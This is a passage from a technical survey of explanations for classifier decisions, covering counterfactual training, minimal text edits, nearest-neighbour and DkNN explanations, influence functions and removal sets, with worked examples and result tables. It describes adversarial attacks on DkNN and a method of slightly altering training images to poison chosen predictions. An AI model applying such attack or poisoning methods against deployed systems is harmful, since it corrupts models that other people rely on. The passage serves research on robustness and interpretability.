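The last step makes unrealistic changes less effective, so later searches have to move closer to the real data. For a feature that people can't change, such as age, the procedure copies the counterfactual's value into the real example before comparing them. Because the two then match on that feature, the comparison doesn't train the network to use it, and the network should come to rely more on other features. Altmeyer and colleagues prove this effect for a linear classifier, under restrictive assumptions about the data.

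Step 3 distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the size of the change, whereas Freiesleben distinguishes them by the true label. A small change can be a legitimate reason for a different decision, for instance when an applicant is just below an income threshold, and this procedure would train the network to ignore that change.

The table compares counterfactual training with ordinary training on five real datasets. The first column shows how much closer the counterfactuals were to real examples of the target class. The second shows the reduction in a measure of the overall difference between the two groups. The third shows the reduction in the size of the change needed when some features had to stay fixed. Asterisks mark results significant at the 1% level.

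| Dataset | Distance to real examples | Difference between groups | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.2% | 34.4%* | 4.0% |
| California housing | 10.7%* | 63.1%* | 44.2%* |
| Credit card default | 10.1%* | 50.4%* | −18.2%* |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7%* | 24.8%* | 66.0%* |
| MNIST | 6.4%* | −70.3% | −35.1%* |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in implausibility of up to 90%, comes from an artificial dataset of concentric circles. The gains on real data are smaller, particularly on MNIST, the only image dataset. The MNIST result in the second column is uninformative because its standard error is 218 percentage points.

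On the credit card data and MNIST, the change needed to alter the decision became larger. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute this to plausible changes having to be larger, and note that small adversarial changes could alter the ordinary MNIST network's decisions. On these datasets, once the counterfactuals were more plausible, some very small changes that had worked before no longer did.

Protecting fixed features didn't always work as intended. On Give Me Some Credit, the network's median sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71, although the necessary change became 66% smaller. Median sensitivity to fixed features fell on the other four real datasets, but only slightly on California housing.

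Accuracy against fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent attacks improved on all the datasets. But the main comparison uses the same counterfactual generator for training and testing, and that generator favours inputs that are typical of the target class according to the network. The results therefore apply more to this kind of counterfactual than to the minimal perturbation. Both plausibility measures also compare counterfactuals with data, and a realistic counterfactual may still not help the person who receives it.

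### Minimal edits to text

Text has no minimal perturbation in the usual sense, because a word can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. Networks convert each word into a list of numbers, and DeepFool could perturb those numbers, but the result normally wouldn't match real words. Replacing it with the nearest real words might undo the change of label. The natural substitute is a minimal edit, the fewest word replacements, insertions or deletions needed to change the label.

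For short texts, a program can test every single-word replacement. A 20-word review and a vocabulary of 50,000 words give about a million candidates. If none of them changes the label, at least two replacements are necessary. Two replacements give about 475 billion candidates, so larger searches need a shortcut. One shortcut is to estimate the effect of replacing word a with word b as (e_b − e_a)·∇f, where e_a and e_b are the lists of numbers that represent the two words and ∇f is the gradient of the score. The program then runs the network on the most promising edits. The estimate uses the same linear approximation as DeepFool, restricted to steps that lead to real words.

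Counting changed words is a crude way to measure the distance between two texts. Suppose a classifier adds up a weight for each word and calls a review favourable if the total is positive. In "a slow but moving film", "slow" has a weight of −2, "moving" has 2.5 and the other words have 0, so the total is 0.5. Replacing "moving" with "dull", which has a weight of −2, lowers the total to −4. Replacing "film" with "movie", which has a weight of −0.7, lowers it to −0.2. Both one-word edits reverse the decision, but only the first gives a good reason for an unfavourable label. The second works because of a quirk in the classifier's weights. People can describe both edits, so a text explanation also needs a check on whether the edit should have changed the label.

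Researchers have also used edited texts as training data. Altmeyer and colleagues describe Polyjuice, a 2021 general-purpose generator of counterfactual text. Its developers improved robustness on several tasks by adding its edits to the training set. A 2023 method, Counterfactual Adversarial Training, generates counterfactuals for the training texts the model is least certain about. Better robustness after such training shows that the edits are good training examples, but not that they explain individual decisions well.

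## Explaining a decision by similar training examples

A minimal perturbation explains a decision with an artificial input, which may not resemble any real case. The doctor asking about the tumour at (10, 10) may prefer to see earlier patients, whose records and outcomes can be checked. Which patients count as similar depends on the distance measure, and their labels provide less information about robustness than they appear to.

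### Distance in pixels and in a representation

The simplest method ranks the training images by the Euclidean distance between their pixel values and those of the input. This ranking depends only on the data, so it would be the same for any classifier and can't explain a particular classifier's decision. Researchers usually solve this by comparing the images' representations, meaning the network's activations at a chosen layer, as in Caruana's 1999 method. Many replace Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two representations, which ignores their lengths.

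The choice can change the neighbours completely. Suppose the tumour classifier has one hidden unit, which computes 3x₁ + 4x₂. Its activation for the tumour at (10, 10) is 70. Three malignant patients compare with the tumour as follows:

| Patient | Distance in measurements | Activation | Difference in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10.9) | 0.9 | 73.6 | 3.6 |
| (11, 10) | 1 | 73 | 3 |
| (14, 7) | 5 | 70 | 0 |

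The patient at (10, 10.9) has the measurements nearest to the tumour's, and the patient at (14, 7) has by far the most distant. Comparing activations instead reverses the order. A doctor might consider the patient at (14, 7) a poor match, but the classifier gives that patient exactly the same scores as the tumour.

*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in a ResNet-18 network for CIFAR-10. For a picture of a blue car on a white background, the early layers retrieved images with similar colours and textures but little structural resemblance. The middle layers retrieved cars with similar bonnets, headlights and wheels. The deepest layers retrieved mostly vehicles in the same class, some of which looked quite unlike the original.

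Most methods measure similarity in the last hidden layer, because it is closest to the decision. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (Yadav and Chaudhuri, 2021) tested this choice on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST by checking how often the nearest training image had the label that the network predicted. From the first layer tested to the last, agreement rose from 32.8% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.2% to 99.8% on MNIST.

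Even with a suitable layer, people may misunderstand why a model treats two images as similar. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may assume the colour matters when the model relies on the shape. One method they describe helps identify the reason for a match by changing the hue or shape of an image and measuring how much its similarity score changes.

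### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed looking for neighbours at every layer. An adversarial image still resembles its correct class in pixels, so its representation must move towards the wrong class somewhere inside the network. They expected the neighbours' labels to reveal this move. Their method, DkNN, keeps the trained network but replaces its final decision with a comparison to training examples:

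1. Run all the training examples through the network and save their representations at each layer.
2. For a new input x, find the k most similar training examples at each layer.
3. For each candidate label j, count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. This count is α(x, j), the nonconformity.
4. Do the same for a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training, using their correct labels.
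5. Calculate pⱼ(x), the share of calibration examples whose count is at least α(x, j), and predict the label with the largest share.

The largest share is the prediction's credibility. A low credibility means that few calibration examples had as much disagreement among their neighbours as the input did. DkNN also outputs a confidence, 1 minus the second-largest share.

Suppose k = 5 and the network has three layers, so each image has 15 neighbours. The table gives the neighbours' labels for a handwritten 6 and for an adversarial copy of it.

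| Layer | Original | Adversarial copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 5, 0 | 6, 6, 6, 5, 0 |
| 2 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 5 | 6, 6, 5, 5, 5 |
| 3 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |

For the original, α(x, 6) = 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. Suppose ten calibration digits have counts of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. Four of the ten are at least 3, so the label 6 gets a share of 0.4. The label 5 has a count of 13 and a share of 0. DkNN therefore predicts 6 with a credibility of 0.4.

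For the adversarial copy, the label 5 has a count of 4 + 2 + 0 = 6, and two calibration digits have counts at least that high. The label 6 has a count of 2 + 3 + 5 = 10, and no calibration digit has a count that high. DkNN predicts 5, the wrong label, but its credibility is only 0.2. Confidence is 1 for both images because no other label has any support, so it doesn't help detect the adversarial copy. Papernot and McDaniel also found high confidence on most inputs and focused on credibility.

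They tested DkNN on MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs, with k set to 75 and calibration sets of 750 or 850 images. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, a version that repeats that method in small steps, and C&W, which looks for a small perturbation. Each table cell gives the original network's accuracy, followed by DkNN's.

| Attack | MNIST | House numbers | Traffic signs |
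|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2%, 99.1% | 90.6%, 90.9% | 93.4%, 93.6% |
| Fast gradient sign | 27.1%, 54.9% | 9.3%, 28.6% | 12.3%, 22.3% |
| Repeated gradient sign | 0.7%, 16.8% | 4.7%, 17.9% | 6.5%, 13.6% |
| C&W | 0.7%, 94.4% | 4.7%, 80.5% | 3.0%, 74.5% |

DkNN recovered most of the correct labels under C&W. An attack designed to find a small perturbation tends to stop just after the network's label changes, when many of the image's neighbours in the earlier layers still have the original label. The repeated gradient steps pushed images farther into the wrong class, and DkNN recovered few of their correct labels. But most of DkNN's remaining errors had low credibility, so a user could in principle reject them.

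Credibility was also low for inputs unlike the training data. When the MNIST network was given pictures of letters, average credibility was 6%, while the network assigned its own predictions an average probability of 33%. Papernot and McDaniel also searched the test sets for images where DkNN had high credibility but disagreed with the official label. Several of these images had wrong or ambiguous labels.

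Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied DkNN to text, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the original networks' on six tasks. They then removed one word at a time and measured how much the share of neighbours that agreed with the prediction fell. To test this on misleading words, they inserted "terribly" before words of praise in 66 favourable film reviews, as in "terribly impressive". When they ranked the words from most negative to most positive, "terribly" had an average rank of 1.7 using the network's own probability and 7.9 using neighbour agreement. The second result better fits the word's meaning in these sentences.

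### Attacks on the neighbours

The attacks in the table targeted the original network and were not designed to change the neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel also tried an attack designed for DkNN. It altered an image until its first-layer representation resembled that of an image from another class. This attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, and on 70.0% of house numbers at 0.1. They argued that the successful images had become ambiguous or actually looked like the wrong digit.

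Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, built a stronger attack. A training example either is or isn't among the k nearest, so a small change to the input usually doesn't change the vote, and the gradient is zero. They replaced this cut-off with a smooth function of distance, so the attack can follow the gradient to move the image closer, at all layers at once, to a group of training images from the wrong class.

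On MNIST, their copy of DkNN classified 98.83% of unaltered digits correctly. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, the earlier attack reduced accuracy only to 88.91%, but the new one reduced it to 17.44%, and to zero at a limit of 0.3. An ℓ2 version with no fixed limit fooled DkNN on every digit, with an average perturbation of 2.16.

Rejecting every prediction with a credibility below 0.1 caught many of these images, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered digits considerably, to 91.15%. It still let through 28% of the adversarial images at the 0.2 limit and 43% at the 0.3 limit. The attack wasn't designed to raise credibility, so one that was could probably get more images through. In a version that allowed ℓ2 perturbations of about 3.5, the adversarial images had an average credibility of 0.38, compared with 0.05 for the smaller perturbations.

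Sitawarin and Wagner show an example in which their attack made a network classify a 6 as a 5. Most of the image's neighbours among the training examples were still sixes in the first layer, but almost all were fives in the last layer. A person who saw only the last layer's neighbours would find strong support for the wrong answer. Agreement among neighbours therefore can't establish that a prediction is robust, because a small perturbation can change the neighbours along with the prediction.

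### What neighbours prove about distance

Neighbours do set an upper bound on the boundary distance, since the boundary can't be farther away than the nearest unlike neighbour u:

Δ(x) ≤ ‖u − x‖

The relevant label for u is the one the network gives it, which may differ from its label in the dataset. The distance must also be measured in input space, even if a search through representations found the neighbour.

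For a continuous network, one can improve this bound. As the input moves in a straight line from x to u, the logits change without jumps, so the two highest must be equal somewhere along the way. One can find such a point by repeatedly halving the line and keeping a half whose ends have different labels. In the toy data, the line from the tumour to the benign patient at (4, 3) is 9.22 long and crosses the boundary after 7.01, compared with a true distance of 7. The two distances are this close only because the line is almost perpendicular to the boundary. On a deep network, as Poché and colleagues warn, a line between two examples may cross the boundary several times, and halving may not find the nearest crossing.

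Poché and colleagues found only one method, KLEOR, that shows nearest unlike neighbours as explanations, where they are called "the nearest miss". One difficulty is that training data are often sparse, so the nearest real case with another label may differ from the input in many ways.

A lower bound is possible for a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Let a be the distance from x to the nearest example of its predicted class, and b the distance to the nearest example of any other class. After a perturbation of size t, the triangle inequality implies that the same-class example is at most a + t away, and that every example of another class is at least b − t away. The label can't change while a + t < b − t, so it is safe for every perturbation smaller than

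(b − a)/2

For the tumour, a is 0.9 and b is 9.22, which gives a safe distance of 4.16. The actual distance to this classifier's boundary is 4.25.

The guaranteed distance equals the true distance to the boundary when x lies on the straight line between the two examples, and is smaller otherwise. Suppose x is at (0, 0), its nearest same-class example is at (0, 3), and an example of another class is at (4, 0). The formula guarantees a distance of 0.5, while the boundary is 0.7 away. Sitawarin and Wagner describe moving straight towards examples of other classes as the optimal attack on a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. In this case, that route reaches the boundary after 0.875, because the shortest route moves away from the same-class example as well as towards the other one.

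This lower bound doesn't carry over to a network, because a network doesn't classify by comparing distances to training examples. For example, a classifier could label a tumour malignant when x₁ + x₂ is more than 19.9. It would give the tumour at (10, 10) and every patient in the toy data the same labels as before, so a and b wouldn't change, but its boundary would be only 0.07 from the tumour.

Searching for neighbours in a representation doesn't solve the problem. If the decision is a one-nearest-neighbour vote in some layer, moving the representation by less than (b − a)/2 can't change it. But if the layers up to that point can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most L, the guarantee for the input is (b − a)/(2L), which is tiny when L is large. Sitawarin and Wagner's experiments fit this account, although both of their classifiers used votes among several neighbours.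 Their ℓ2 attack needed an average perturbation of 6.57 to fool a nearest-neighbour vote on MNIST pixels, about three times what it needed for DkNN.

### How far apart the classes are

Networks might have decision boundaries close to images because images of different classes are close together. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class in four datasets. For each dataset, the table gives the smallest such distance and the perturbation limit that robustness tests typically use.

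| Dataset | Closest pair in the training set | Closest test and training images | Typical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The closest training images of different classes differ by about 3 times the typical perturbation limit for house numbers, 7 times for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 36 times for Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. Yang and colleagues left a few exceptions out of these figures. The 73,257 house-number images, for example, include one that appears twice with different labels and another that is very noisy.

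These distances are much larger than the perturbations that fool ordinary networks. In Papernot and McDaniel's experiments, changes of at most 0.25 per pixel reduced an MNIST network's accuracy to 0.7%, but every MNIST test image differs from every training image of another class by at least 0.812 in some pixel. The nearest unlike neighbour therefore gives a correct but very loose upper bound.

Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are separated. Suppose that any two possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier compares an input with every possible image of each class and chooses the class of the nearest one. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. With a = 0 and b = 2r, the argument for one-nearest-neighbour classifiers gives a safe distance of r. If the CIFAR-10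 training set were representative of all possible images, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on perturbation size.

But no one has the full set of possible images, so a new image's distance to the nearest known example of its own class isn't 0, and it can be larger than the distance to another class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this "misalignment" and points out that separation doesn't prevent it. For example, a picture of a dog could be 0.3 from the nearest picture of a cat but 0.4 from the nearest picture of a dog. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier would then mislabel it, and the label would stay wrong under any change smaller than the safe distance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier differs from a one-nearest-neighbour classifier on any finite sample.

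The measurements are still good evidence that the data don't force boundaries to lie so close to images. Calculations described in the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) support a similar conclusion. They use the distance between classes to find the lowest possible error under attack, which for MNIST and CIFAR-10 was below the error of the best defences. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to training methods, which either let the network's scores change too quickly near the data or produce robustness that doesn't extend well to new images. Adding dropout to two robust training methods reduced the second problem.

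### Whether the neighbours reflect the model

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) divides faithfulness into two properties. One of them, consistency, means that inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. Suppose ten new patients have the same earlier patient as their nearest neighbour, and therefore the same explanation, and the model labels eight of them malignant and two benign. Consistency is 0.8 for each of the eight and 0.2 for each of the two, or 0.68 on average.

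Sufficiency means that if an explanation applies to another input, that input should get the same prediction, even if the system would explain it differently. This is harder to assess when the explanation is a neighbour, such as an earlier patient, because someone has to decide when that patient "applies" to a new one. If the earlier patient has to be the nearest, a doctor can't check this without the whole dataset. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest requiring the earlier patient to be within a fixed distance instead, which is easier to verify.

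Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared similarity measures on image, text and tabular data with three tests:

- In the randomisation test, they ranked the training examples by similarity to an input, first with the trained network and then with one whose weights were random. If the rankings barely differ, the measure ignores what the network learned.
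- In the class test, the most similar training example must belong to the class that the network predicted.
- In the subclass test, they merged the original classes at random into two groups and trained a network to tell the groups apart. The most similar example must come from the same original class, so a cat shouldn't have a frog as its explanation.

The percentages in the table are average pass rates. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which reuses the two class tests, gives the pass rate for a random choice as one divided by the number of classes, or 10% for ten equally common classes.

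| Similarity measure | Randomisation test | Class test | Subclass test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw input | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Euclidean, last hidden layer | Passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Cosine of loss gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

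The last hidden layer did much better than the raw input on the class test but no better on the subclass test. A likely reason is that this layer only has to separate the groups, so it can discard differences within them.

The dot product multiplies matching activations and adds up the results, which favours examples with large activations. For an input with the representation (1, 1), an identical example has a dot product of 2, while an example at (10, 0) has one of 10. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few examples with large activations came up repeatedly as explanations for unrelated images. Cosine similarity avoids this by dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors.

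The best measure compares how training on each of two examples would change the network's weights, so it is related to influence scores. It uses the training example's label, which makes its 99.6% on the class test less impressive. For logistic regression with two classes, for example, it equals the cosine between the inputs, with the sign flipped if the labels differ. Its result on the subclass test is more informative because the labels there don't identify the original classes.

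It is also debatable whether an explanation should always pass the class test. Hanawa and colleagues worry that people will distrust a correct prediction if the supporting example has another label. But DkNN uses such disagreements to detect unreliable predictions, so a measure that never shows them can't be used for this purpose.

Papernot and McDaniel's own example has this limitation. A ResNet labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and an earlier study had used the mistake as evidence of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten nearest training images from the predicted class and found seven Black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. These images suggested that the ball mattered too, but the evidence for this came from changing the photograph. When the researchers cropped out the ball, the prediction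 changed to "racket", and the nearest training images in that class showed white tennis players on grass.

### Removing the neighbours or relying on them alone

If a prediction depends on the image's nearest training examples, removing them from the training data should affect it. Yadav and Chaudhuri tested this for 500 test images per dataset. For each image, they removed its k nearest training examples, measured in the last layer, and retrained the network from scratch. The table gives the share of test images whose predicted label changed.

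| Neighbours removed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 21.2% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 23.2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 22.8% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 23.4% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 19.5% |

Removing twenty neighbours had no more effect than removing one. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining examples contain enough information to replace the missing ones. This could explain why the effect did not grow, but not why removing one of 50,000 images would change a fifth of the CIFAR-10 labels. Retraining alone is a more likely cause, because networks trained from different random starting points disagree on some images.

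Their loss measurements support this. On CIFAR-10, the loss on the test image fell in about 70% of cases after they removed its neighbours and retrained. If the neighbours had supported the prediction, the loss should have risen. The retrained networks were apparently better than the original. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no control in which they retrained without removing anything, so the experiment can't show whether the neighbours mattered.

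Dong and colleagues' method, EBE-DNN, finds the k nearest training images at one layer and predicts the most common label among them, so the neighbours themselves determine the prediction. If k is 10, each neighbour contributes one tenth of the vote, and the explanation includes every vote.

On CIFAR-10, this matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-18 at layers 16 and 19, but accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the middle layers gave the best results and sometimes beat the original network. The number of neighbours mattered much less than the choice of layer.

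Similar accuracy doesn't make the neighbours a faithful explanation of the original network. Dong and colleagues compare only accuracy, and two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of inputs. In Yadav and Chaudhuri's test, the nearest neighbour in the last layer disagreed with the CIFAR-10 network on 11.9% of images. The neighbours are the real reason for a decision only if the neighbour-based classifier makes it. Even then, the network determines which images count as near, and the neighbours don't explain how.

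### Whether neighbours help people catch errors

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 non-experts to judge whether a network's label for an image was correct. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, and others saw heatmaps of important pixels. The network had labeled a third of the images in the pool correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third, and the remaining third were adversarial.

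On ImageNet, people who saw neighbours were right 76.08% of the time, and those who saw only the confidence were right 72.44% of the time. On a harder set of dog breeds, seeing neighbours lowered accuracy from 61.71% to 57.20%. Most people know what a parrot looks like but can't tell similar dog breeds apart, so three pictures of the predicted breed may make a wrong label look plausible. If each person's trials had the same mix of right and wrong labels as the pool, someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than either group was on the dogs.

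Other studies also found that neighbours can influence people's judgement. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked people to predict whether a classifier would label an image correctly. Seeing the nearest neighbours improved their predictions, but it also seemed to affect how they classified the image themselves. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with handwritten digits, in which people who saw neighbours judged the network's mistakes to be "less incorrect" than people who didn't.

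Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, tested explanations on unaltered photographs that networks confidently misclassify. Their 160 participants predicted which of two labels the network would choose. An algorithm chose two examples from each class to teach people what the network would do, rather than selecting nearest neighbours. According to the fitted model, examples raised a typical participant's accuracy on these photographs from 26% to 35%, while heatmaps raised it to 49%. Examples made people more willing to expect a mistake even when the network was right, which lowered their accuracy on correctly classified ordinary photographs from 97% to 88%.

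Showing neighbours from several classes may work better than showing only those that support the prediction. *PCNN* (2023) compares showing people five neighbours from the predicted class with showing them one from each of several probable classes, and reports that the second improves their accuracy at telling similar categories apart. If a dog's breed is uncertain, for example, a person can compare the photograph with examples of the most likely breeds.

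## Explaining a decision by influential training examples

An earlier patient's tumour can closely resemble the one at (10, 10) without having affected its label. If fifty other patients have almost the same measurements, training without that patient would produce nearly the same boundary. A patient with very different measurements may have moved the boundary a long way. Finding the training examples behind a decision therefore requires working out how the prediction would change if each example were left out of training. That change is the example's influence.

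The training example most similar to an input can influence the prediction less than the least similar one, as a regression with one parameter shows. The model predicts y = θx, where θ minimises the average of ½(y − θx)² over three training examples: A at (1, 1), B at (2, 2) and C at (5, 8). The best θ is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², or 45/30 = 1.5, so the model predicts 3 for a new input of x = 2. B is the most similar example, since its x is also 2, but removing it and refitting changes the prediction only to 3.15. Removing C, the least similar example, and refitting changes the prediction to 2.

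### The influence function

Refitting is easy with three examples, but measuring the influence of each of 50,000 training images this way would take 50,000 training runs. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted a shortcut that statisticians had used since the 1970s to estimate the effect of every example from a single trained model.

Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and let θ̂ be the weights that minimise it. The derivation goes as follows:

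1. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero: ∇R(θ̂) = 0.
2. Give one example z a small extra weight ε. Training now minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and the minimum moves to θ̂ + Δ, where ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. If Δ is small, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is about HΔ, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. The second term is about ε∇L(z, θ̂), because the correction to it is a product of two small numbers.
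4. Solving for the change in the weights gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
5. Every example has a weight of 1/n in R, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The weights then change by H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)/n.
6. Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on a test input gives the change in that loss: ∇L(z_test, θ̂)·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)/n.

Like DeepFool, this method replaces a curved function with a linear approximation and takes one Newton step, but it does so in the space of weights rather than inputs.

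In the regression, H is the average of x², which is 10, and the gradient for an example is −x(y − θx). For C, the gradient is −5 × 0.5 = −2.5, so removing C should change θ by −2.5/(10 × 3) = −0.083. The table compares these estimates with the results of refitting.

| Example removed | Gradient | Estimated change in θ | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, (1, 1) | 0.5 | +0.0167 | +0.0172 |
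| B, (2, 2) | 2 | +0.0667 | +0.0769 |
| C, (5, 8) | −2.5 | −0.0833 | −0.5 |

The signs and the ranking are right, but the estimate for C is only a sixth of the true change. Step 3 uses the Hessian of the full training set, and C supplies 25 of the 30 in the sum of squares. Removing C therefore makes the Hessian much smaller, so θ shifts more than estimated. With thousands of examples, each usually supplies a tiny share, and the error is small. Removing an extreme outlier or a large group of examples can still cause a large error.

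For a network with a million weights, H would have a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never compute it in full. They find H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂) with an iterative method that needs only products of H with a vector, then combine the result with each training example's gradient.

They tested the estimates by removing examples. For logistic regression on MNIST, with 55,000 training images, the estimated changes closely matched the real ones for the 500 most influential images. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential. After removing an image, they continued training from the existing weights rather than starting from random ones, a choice that later became important.

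### Influence in real classifiers

In logistic regression, the influence of a training example on a test prediction is the similarity between the two inputs, with two adjustments. Training examples count for more if the model fits them badly or if they vary in a direction in which few others do. These adjustments can reverse the sign of the influence. When Koh and Liang trained a model to tell 1s from 7s, some training 7s made it less likely to recognise a particular 7 in the test set. The dot product of the two images' pixel values can't show this, because it is never negative.

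They also compared two classifiers that both correctly recognised a picture of a clownfish. One was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, that compared images by pixel distance. Nearby training images of fish mostly helped it classify the picture correctly, nearby images of dogs mostly hurt, and distant images had almost no influence. The other was a pre-trained Inception network with a newly trained last layer. For this network, images of either animal could help or hurt, and some of the most helpful were of dogs. A list of similar examples would be unlikely to include a dog as a reason for the label "fish".

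In an example closer to the doctor's question, Koh and Liang trained logistic regression to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children in the data, three had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of those who hadn't, so three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four remaining training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model's weights did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child.

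The same mathematics can be used to find the change to a training image that does the most damage to a chosen prediction. The Inception network for dogs and fish correctly classified 591 of 600 test images. For 57% of these, Koh and Liang could reverse the prediction by changing one of the 1,800 training images so slightly that its pixel values, once rounded to 8 bits, stayed the same. Changing two images was enough for 77%, and changing ten was enough for all but one. The altered images are adversarial training examples, which move the decision boundary past an unchanged test image. The small training set and retraining only the last layer made the attack easier, and Koh and Liang expected it to be harder with more data.

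### Removing enough examples to flip a prediction

The training-set counterpart of boundary distance is k, the smallest number of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction. Trying every subset is impractical, so Yang and colleagues estimate each example's influence, meaning how much removing it would change the predicted probability. They rank the examples whose removal would push the prediction towards the other class, then add up their effects until the estimated probability crosses the classification threshold. A second version then updates the weights as if those examples were gone, recalculates the influences and looks for a smaller set within the first.

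The search can fail even when a very small set exists. Suppose the regression labels an input "high" when its prediction is above 2.5. Removing C flips the label at x = 2, so k is 1. But by the influence-function estimate, removing C lowers the prediction only from 3 to 2.83, and removing A or B raises it, so the search would find nothing.

The table gives results for logistic regression on text representations from BERT, a language network. Both percentages are shares of all test texts, and the last column covers only the texts for which the search found a set.

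| Task | Training texts | Search found a set | Retraining flipped the label | Average size of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 79% | 72% | 303 |
| Student essays | 11,678 | 9% | 8% | 135 |
| Emotions | 9,025 | 83% | 71% | 327 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 53% | 44% | 239 |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 90% | 68% | 569 |

Yang and colleagues write that retraining almost always flips the prediction. That is fair for most of the tasks, but about a quarter of the sets of tweets failed to flip it. The simpler version of the search found larger sets of tweets, averaging 858, and retraining flipped slightly more labels (73%), so some of the smaller sets were evidently too small.

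They suggest using these sets to contest decisions. One model denied an "A" to an essay about a cyclist that deserved one. Removing a single training essay, about the mood of a memoir, would have changed the grade, and the student could argue that the memoir essay was irrelevant. However, removing any one of several sets may flip the same prediction, and the examples in a set may be good data.

*Datamodels* (2022) extends the question to deep networks, but requires a lot of computation. The method trains many networks, up to 300,000 for CIFAR-10, on random subsets of the training images. For each test image, it records the margin, which is positive when the network classifies the image correctly. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the margin from which training images were present and gives each of them a weight. Removing the images with the largest weights should lower the margin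 most. The method removes 10, 20, 40 or more of these images, retrains several networks each time, and estimates how many removals would bring the average margin to zero.

For about half of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough to cause a misclassification on average. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Retraining confirmed more than 90% of these estimates. A confirmed set gives only an upper bound on the smallest number of removals needed, just as an attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Mislabelling is more damaging than removal. Giving wrong labels to 35 chosen images flipped half of the predictions.

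The same search worked much less well when it ranked training images by influence functions, by distance in a representation or by a method that traces gradients through training. With these rankings, it needed more than 600 removals to flip a fifth of the predictions. Yet the images with the largest weights looked like the test image. For CIFAR-10, influential images therefore usually resemble the test image, though many others that resemble it have little influence.

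### Whether fragile predictions lie near the boundary

Linear approximations show how k and boundary distance are related. If f(x) is the gap between the two highest logits, then roughly

Δ(x) ≈ |f(x)| / ‖∇ₓf(x)‖

k ≈ |f(x)| / (average effect of one removal on f(x))

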